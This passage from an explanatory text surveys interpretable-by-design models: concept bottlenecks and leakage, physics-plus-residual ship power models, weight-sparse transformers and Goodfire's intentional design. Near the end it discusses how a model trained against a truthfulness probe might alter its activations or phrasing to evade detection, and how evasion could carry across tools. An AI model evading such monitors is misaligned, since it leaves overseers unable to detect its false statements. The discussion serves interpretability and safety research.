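If the first stage rates narrowing as 2 and spurs as 1, the severity is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.5, or 1.9. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can change the spur rating to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.4. Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for the second stage instead of a weighted sum like this one. A weighted sum was just as accurate before any corrections, but corrections improved it less, and the researchers could not explain why.

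The bottleneck model was as accurate as an ordinary network on knee X-rays, with a typical error of 0.42 grades against 0.44. Correcting just two concepts reduced its error to about 0.3. The corrections came from stored ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how much radiologists would improve the model in practice. On photographs of 200 bird species, versions that learned the concepts separately from the species were wrong about 24 per cent of the time, against 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. But when Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds behind the birds, the ordinary network's error rose to 63 per cent, while the bottleneck models' error stayed below 50 per cent.

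The main drawback is the amount of labelling, since ten ratings for each of the 36,369 knee examples come to more than 360,000. Needing fewer examples can offset some of this work, and one bottleneck model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. The first stage is still an ordinary network, however, so a radiologist can see that it reported a spur but not how it detected one.

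The ratings can also carry information that their names don't mention, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose a clinic refers patients who have narrowing, a spur or both. The first stage gives narrowing a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "present". Training rewards correct referrals as well as correct ratings, and might produce these scores:

| Patient has | Refer? | Score for narrowing |
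|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | 0.1 |
| A spur only | yes | 0.4 |
| Narrowing only | yes | 0.9 |
| Both | yes | 0.9 |

All four scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so a test of the ratings would find no mistakes. But the second stage can now refer everyone who scores above 0.25 for narrowing and ignore the rating for spurs. If a radiologist then corrected the spur rating, the referral would not change.

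Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) study a similar case in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* and measure leakage in bits of information. If each sign independently affects half the patients, knowing whether a patient has narrowing provides 0.31 bits about the referral. The score in the table provides 0.81 bits, which is enough to determine the referral completely, so half a bit has leaked.

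They also describe a more dangerous case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the score for aggressiveness may also contain hints about spread. A doctor who corrects that score would erase those hints and change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the correction. Scores can carry extra information even when the named concepts are irrelevant to the task. According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), scores for "4" and "5" helped a model tell odd digits from even ones in images that contained no 4s or 5s.

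Parisini and colleagues say that designers can prevent leakage by training the two stages separately and rounding each score to yes or no, although the earlier paper suggested that some might remain even with rounded scores. These measures make the model less accurate whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real lists are nearly always incomplete. A model can't identify reptiles reliably if its list leaves out scales. Espinosa Zarlenga would allow some leakage, as long as training also rewards the model for giving the right answer after an expert has supplied every concept. That should keep experts' corrections useful, which is enough for a doctor working with the model. It doesn't help someone who has to vouch for the model, because part of the reason for each answer is still missing from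 the list.

### Known equations with a learned remainder

Engineers often know most of the law that a device follows. Bourchas and Papalambrou (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction*, predicted the engine power that a ship needs by adding a learned correction to a known formula:

power = c × speedⁿ + learned remainder

The ship's sea trials in calm water supply *c* and *n*, and *n* is usually close to 3. The model learns only the remainder, which covers the effects of wind, waves and hull fouling. If the ship needs 5,000 kilowatts at 12 knots in calm water and *n* is 3, it needs 5,000 × (15 ÷ 12)³, or about 9,770 kilowatts, at 15 knots. If it uses 5,400 kilowatts at 12 knots in a headwind, the remainder is 400. An engineer can check the 5,000 against the sea trials, so only the 400 is in doubt.

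Bourchas and Papalambrou trained three kinds of model on five months of data from a ship in service, with and without the formula. The table shows the average error in kilowatts on data they had held back:

| Learning method | Without the formula | With the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Many decision trees combined | 122 | 149 |
| Neural network | 163 | 219 |
| Neural network trained to respect the power law | 144 | 171 |

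The formula made all three less accurate. But the researchers had picked the test data at random from the same five months, so the test mostly covered conditions already in the training data. At higher speeds, where there was little or no data, the tree model without the formula sometimes predicted that power would level off as the ship went faster, which is physically wrong. With the formula, predicted power kept rising smoothly. The researchers judged this from the shape of the curves and reported no separate error for those speeds, so the hybrids' predictions there are more plausible but not necessarily accurate.

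The unreadable part did not always shrink either. When it had to learn only the remainder, the best neural network went from six layers of 256 neurons to four layers of 64, but the best tree model grew from 40 trees to 500. The main advantage is that an engineer can limit how much the unreadable part changes the prediction. If the software caps the remainder at a tenth of the calm-water figure, the prediction at 12 knots must fall between 4,500 and 5,500 kilowatts, whatever the trees compute.

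Hybrids can also need less data. *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning* (2025) reports that they consistently beat a pure neural network even with far fewer training examples. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) describes a model of a six-rotor drone that needed only three minutes of data, because the designers supplied the equations for how a rigid body moves and the model just had to learn thrust and air resistance.

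The two parts stay separate only if training can't adjust both. If it can, it might settle on a calm-water figure of 4,000 and a remainder of 1,400, which also add up to 5,400, but the first number would no longer describe calm water. Bourchas and Papalambrou avoided this by taking the formula from sea trials. *PE-MHL* (2026) says that nobody has fully solved the problem of the network distorting the physics when designers have to fit both to the same data, especially if the data are noisy. For most of what a language model does, there is no equation to start from.

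### Networks with few connections

Designers of a language model can still limit how its parts connect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI did this with its sparse models of Python code, including the one that closes quotation marks. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. The designers set the number of connections, but where they go and what they do are learned in training.

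Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or similarly small units) and nine connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so the circuit is nearly a separate part in Herbert Simon's sense.

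Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a model's mistake. In Python, a list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets instead of one. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to call for two. Two open brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 average 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 produced by one bracket in ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

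Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the leading models. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still say it is difficult to keep such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than large language models have. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between them at each layer. Changing the type of quotation mark in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's answer, but the researchers call these results preliminary.

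One follow-up, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. The search even found a circuit for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The circuit needed about 30 nodes and was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

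In a more realistic task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. On sentences about two men or two women, the whole model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong. The follow-up attributes this failure to the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile.

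In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time, had an AI model write a rule describing the text on which that weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. So even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable short description. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

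Limiting how many neurons are active may have smaller drawbacks than limiting how many connections exist. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. Given a written description of a neuron, an AI model correctly predicted whether the neuron would respond to a passage 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Their measurements suggest that reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight does not hurt performance if the layers are made about 2.3 times as wide. They tested this only on small models and simple stories. Like the redesigned InceptionV1 that Cammarata trained, the model shows that a designer's choices affect how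 readable neurons become.

### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes *intentional design*, which leaves a model's structure alone and controls what the model learns from each example. For example, a model trained on arithmetic problems written in a pirate's voice gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate which features each training step would strengthen, so that the developer can keep the improvement in arithmetic and reject the pirate voice.

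Simply deleting the pirate feature from each step doesn't work for long, because the data still reward talking like a pirate and the model learns another way to do it. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem, but so far its methods can only shape fairly simple behaviour and rewire small circuits. The method also requires extra computation during training, and it can only be as good as the tools that label the features.

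Critics of such methods worry that training against an internal measure makes the measure unreliable. A model that loses reward whenever a probe detects a false statement may stop making false statements, or it may change its activations so that the probe no longer detects them. *Steerling-8B* raises a related objection to a language model from another company, Guide Labs. Training seems to push that model's internal features to match labelled concepts, so the model might appear to use those concepts even if they have no effect on its answers.

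Goodfire acknowledges that simple versions of its approach fail in this way. When it trained a model to make fewer false statements, it therefore ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training couldn't change the copy's activations, so the model could earn more reward only by writing different text. Goodfire reports that this method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model. This is encouraging, but the model might still learn to write false statements in a style that the probe misses, and the result concerns only one kind of fault.

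The objection matters more for safety claims. Amodei hopes to use interpretability to check finished models, and a check is weaker if developers have already trained the model to pass it. Goodfire suggests using fast tools during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for the final test. But it points out that the most successful tools share assumptions about how networks store information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others. Nobody has tested this approach on a leading model.

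### What an engineer gets back

An engineer who repairs a kettle knows its parts, the laws they obey and what the maker intended each one to do. Each approach restores some of this knowledge:

| Approach | What it restores | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Small readable model | All the parts and how they combine | Laws that hold beyond the data |
| Concept bottleneck | A specification of the steps in between | How the model recognises each concept, and whether other information leaks through |
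| Hybrid | A known law for the main effect | An explanation of the remainder |
| Weight-sparse network | Small parts with few connections | What most of the parts are for |
| Intentional design | Some say over what the model should learn | A list of parts, and an independent check that the model learned only that |

The first three approaches require knowing a lot about the task in advance, such as which columns of a table matter, which signs radiologists look for, or how a ship's power varies with its speed. People who have that knowledge can often build a model that an expert can check, without giving up much. A bank that must explain its lending decisions can use a scorecard. If the bank also wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about mortgages, only the last two approaches apply to the chatbot's language model, and neither can yet explain a model that large.
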